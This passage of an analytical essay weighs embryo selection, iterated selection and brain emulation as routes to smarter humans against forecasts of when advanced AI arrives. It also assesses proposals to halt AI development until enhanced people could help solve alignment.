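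Brothers and sisters differ partly because each gets a different random half of each parent's genes. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that these genetic differences have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, compared with 15 for IQ in the whole population. If parents choose the best of *n* embryos, then

expected gain = 7.5 × *E*(*n*),

where *E*(*n*) is the average value, in standard deviations, of the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve. For ten draws it is 1.54, so the best of ten embryos should be about 11.5 points above a randomly chosen one. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) compares this to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

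That calculation assumes that parents can read an embryo's full genetic potential. In practice, they get a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants and only partly predicts intelligence. To correct for this, we can replace the 7.5 with 15 × *r* / √2, where *r* is the score's correlation with intelligence after removing the influence of family background. Dividing by √2 accounts for scores varying less among siblings than among strangers. Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5 corresponds to an *r* of 0.71.

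Real polygenic scores are well below that. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay by a geneticist, the scores available when it appeared explained 4.9 per cent of the variation in IQ. That makes *r* about 0.22 and the gain from ten embryos 3.6 points. By the essay's estimate, scores of this type could explain at most 14 per cent, for a gain of about 6 points. By comparison, a person's IQ score changes by 8 points on average when they retake the test a month later.

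A newer commercial score has an *r* of about 0.36 among British siblings who took a short reasoning test, which would give a gain of 5.8 points, just under the sceptic's ceiling. But a test that takes a few minutes is a noisy measure of intelligence, and correcting for this noise raises *r* to about 0.45 and the gain to 7.3 points. The correction is reasonable, since parents care about how clever the child is. However, the company has kept its method secret, so outsiders can't check how it built the score.

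| Embryos | Full genetic potential (*r* = 0.71) | Score that explains 4.9% (*r* = 0.22) | Newer commercial score (*r* = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 8.7 points | 2.7 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 5.9 points | 12.0 points |

A score can partly reflect the home that someone grew up in. Parents who did well at school pass on their genes and also provide a home with books, so a score can predict a stranger's IQ from genes that only indicate a bookish home. Embryos from the same couple would all grow up in the same home, so this part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing between them. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (2019) found that predictions of IQ and school achievement were 60 per cent weaker within families than between them. The newer commercial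 score is only about 12 per cent weaker within families.

Few couples have ten healthy embryos to choose from, and many embryos never lead to a birth, so the typical gain would be smaller. Embryo selection could still matter for research if many people used it. About 135 people in every 100,000 have an IQ above 145. If selection raised the average by 7.3 points, that number would rise to about 600, though none of them would be a superintelligence.

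For much larger gains, Shulman and Bostrom considered repeating the selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. Scientists would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, combine these into new embryos, and select again. Five rounds that each added 11.5 points would add about 57, though later rounds would probably add less as the useful variation ran out. The method requires a reliable way to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells, and the children would be less closely related to the couple raising them.

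### The dates set against AI

Even if parents choose an embryo in 2027, the child won't turn 20 until the late 2040s. People who expect AI soon and people who expect it later draw opposite conclusions from this.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it a lot. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports much later dates for AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone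 with an excellent record of predictions) chose 2047.

| Method | Earliest plausible date | If AI arrives around 2027 | If AI arrives in 2047–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selected in 2027 | Adult in the late 2040s | About 20 years too late | About level |
| Five rounds of selection, if scientists could start in 2027 | Adult around 2050 | About 23 years too late | Level or slightly late |
| Human brain emulation | Late 2040s, perhaps decades later | At least 20 years too late | Level at best |

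"Level" is too favorable to embryo selection, because someone born in 2028 wouldn't finish a doctorate and start serious research until about age 27, in 2055. Even on the later forecast, AI would be better than most professionals before the selected children had contributed much.

The two forecasts concern different milestones, and a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the institute's. This difference doesn't explain most of the gap, because the other milestone, beating top experts at virtually all tasks, is at least as demanding. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before AI settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

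Recent measurements support the earlier dates. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reports that this length has grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and that it doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a year's work, in the autumn of 2028. A child selected as an embryo in early 2027 would then be about one year old. The trend may not continue, and METR mostly uses software tasks with answers it can check, which are easier for AI than many other kinds of work. But the trend would have to slow a great deal for the child to grow up before AI reaches 2,000 hours.

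### Halting AI until people are smarter

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhanced humans can't win a race against AI, so they want to halt AI research. In the web companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "humanity should be augmenting humans", but that this is no substitute for a halt. They hope smarter people could find a way out of the danger, above all by working out how to align an AI before anyone builds a superintelligent one.

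TsviBT, who works on intelligence amplification, makes the fullest case for this plan in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He mainly argues that good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones. For example, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. He concludes that extra intelligence should help safety more than it helps recklessness. Bostrom's case for enhancing people first also depends on this claim. TsviBT adds that if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, people would have less reason to gamble on AI.

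He also uses Bostrom's "reversal test". He argues that making people less intelligent presumably wouldn't reduce the risk from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. This argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who thinks that clever people are building dangerous AI could answer that a less intelligent population would be safer, since it would build AI more slowly.

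The worry that smarter people would build AI sooner is serious, and Bostrom expected them to do so. TsviBT replies that cleverer AI researchers would see the danger more easily and would not want to die. He also thinks that if many obviously smarter people called the work too dangerous, others would find it hard to keep their morale up. So far, though, warnings from Hinton, who is as eminent as anyone in the field, haven't stopped the companies, and TsviBT himself grants that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs. His better reply is that if society steers its cleverest people into dangerous work, somebody has to fix that, and fixing it will also take intelligence, though this helps only if the fix comes before the AI.

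Enhanced people might also want different things from everyone else. This seems a minor worry for someone 7 IQ points smarter than their siblings would have been, since families already contain larger differences. It is a greater worry with repeated selection, which could produce people outside the known human range, and genes that affect intelligence can affect other traits too. Emulations are riskier still. The essay on emulation and the AI transition compares small errors in the rules for how neurons change to long-term drug use, which can alter a person's personality and emotions while leaving them recognisable. A project that relied on such minds to decide what a superintelligence should value would need a way to detect these changes.

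Access is another problem. TsviBT argues that enhancement strengthens the majority's ability to restrain reckless people, but only if it is widely available. If few people can get it, the reckless might be among them, or the enhanced minority might stop caring about other people's rules. Cheap fertility treatment wouldn't solve this alone, because genetic scores work best for the populations researchers have studied most. The newer commercial score, developed using data from people of European descent, is about a third weaker for African Americans. Doctors may also be slow to offer the tests. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, advises against using such scores alone to choose embryos in routine care.

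The largest difficulty is the length of the halt. If AI would otherwise arrive around 2027, it would have to be delayed about 20 years for the first selected children to grow up, and closer to 30 for them to become researchers and solve the problem. A treatment that made adults much smarter would shorten the wait, but none exists yet.

In November 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six weeks would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One company's delay achieves little while its competitors continue, and Anthropic also continued its own smaller-scale research. A 20-year halt would be about 170 times as long as six weeks, and it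 would have to bind every company and government able to train such a model.

The halt would also get harder to enforce over time. If computing became ten times cheaper every decade, a training run that cost a billion dollars at the start would cost ten million after two decades, and far more organisations could afford one and hide it. Governments could slow this by restricting chips as well, but that would make the agreement more expensive to keep. TsviBT says nobody knows how to persuade nearly everyone not to build such an AI for a century, and he concludes that people need more intelligence to solve this too. The plan is partly circular, because people of ordinary intelligence would have to start the halt and maintain it for at least two decades before anyone smarter could help.

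### Whether AI could speed up enhancement

AI might shorten the wait, since it already does much of the work of mapping brains. It can do less for embryo selection. Better software could bring the gain from ten embryos closer to Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 points, and it might help scientists make eggs and sperm from stem cells, but the children would still take 20 years to grow up.

AI could speed up brain emulation more than it could speed up methods that require waiting for children to grow up. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts it will do so for the whole project, because many steps depend on earlier ones and on how fast chemicals soak into tissue. If half of a 20-year project is laboratory work that AI can't speed up, the project will take at least ten years even if AI finishes everything else instantly.

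The essay on emulation and the AI transition estimates how long a human emulation would take if superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow. The AI would have to work out how neurons respond and change, test the result on a whole mouse brain, and only then scan a human one. Scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, and the chemical preparation alone would take several weeks however many machines there were. The essay's estimate for the whole process is six months if everything works the first time, but more probably over a year. That is much sooner than the late 2040s, but the separate superintelligence would still come first.

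The order would change only if AI sped up the research while still too weak to be dangerous. A halt could allow this by banning more powerful general systems but not tools such as PATHFINDER. Even then, the first emulations would be few and slow. Each would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, to run at ordinary human speed, so one per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2027 could run about 50. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that investing in emulation now would be worthwhile mainly if a global moratorium on AI gave the technology time to mature and emulations then greatly reduced the risk. It considers both unlikely.
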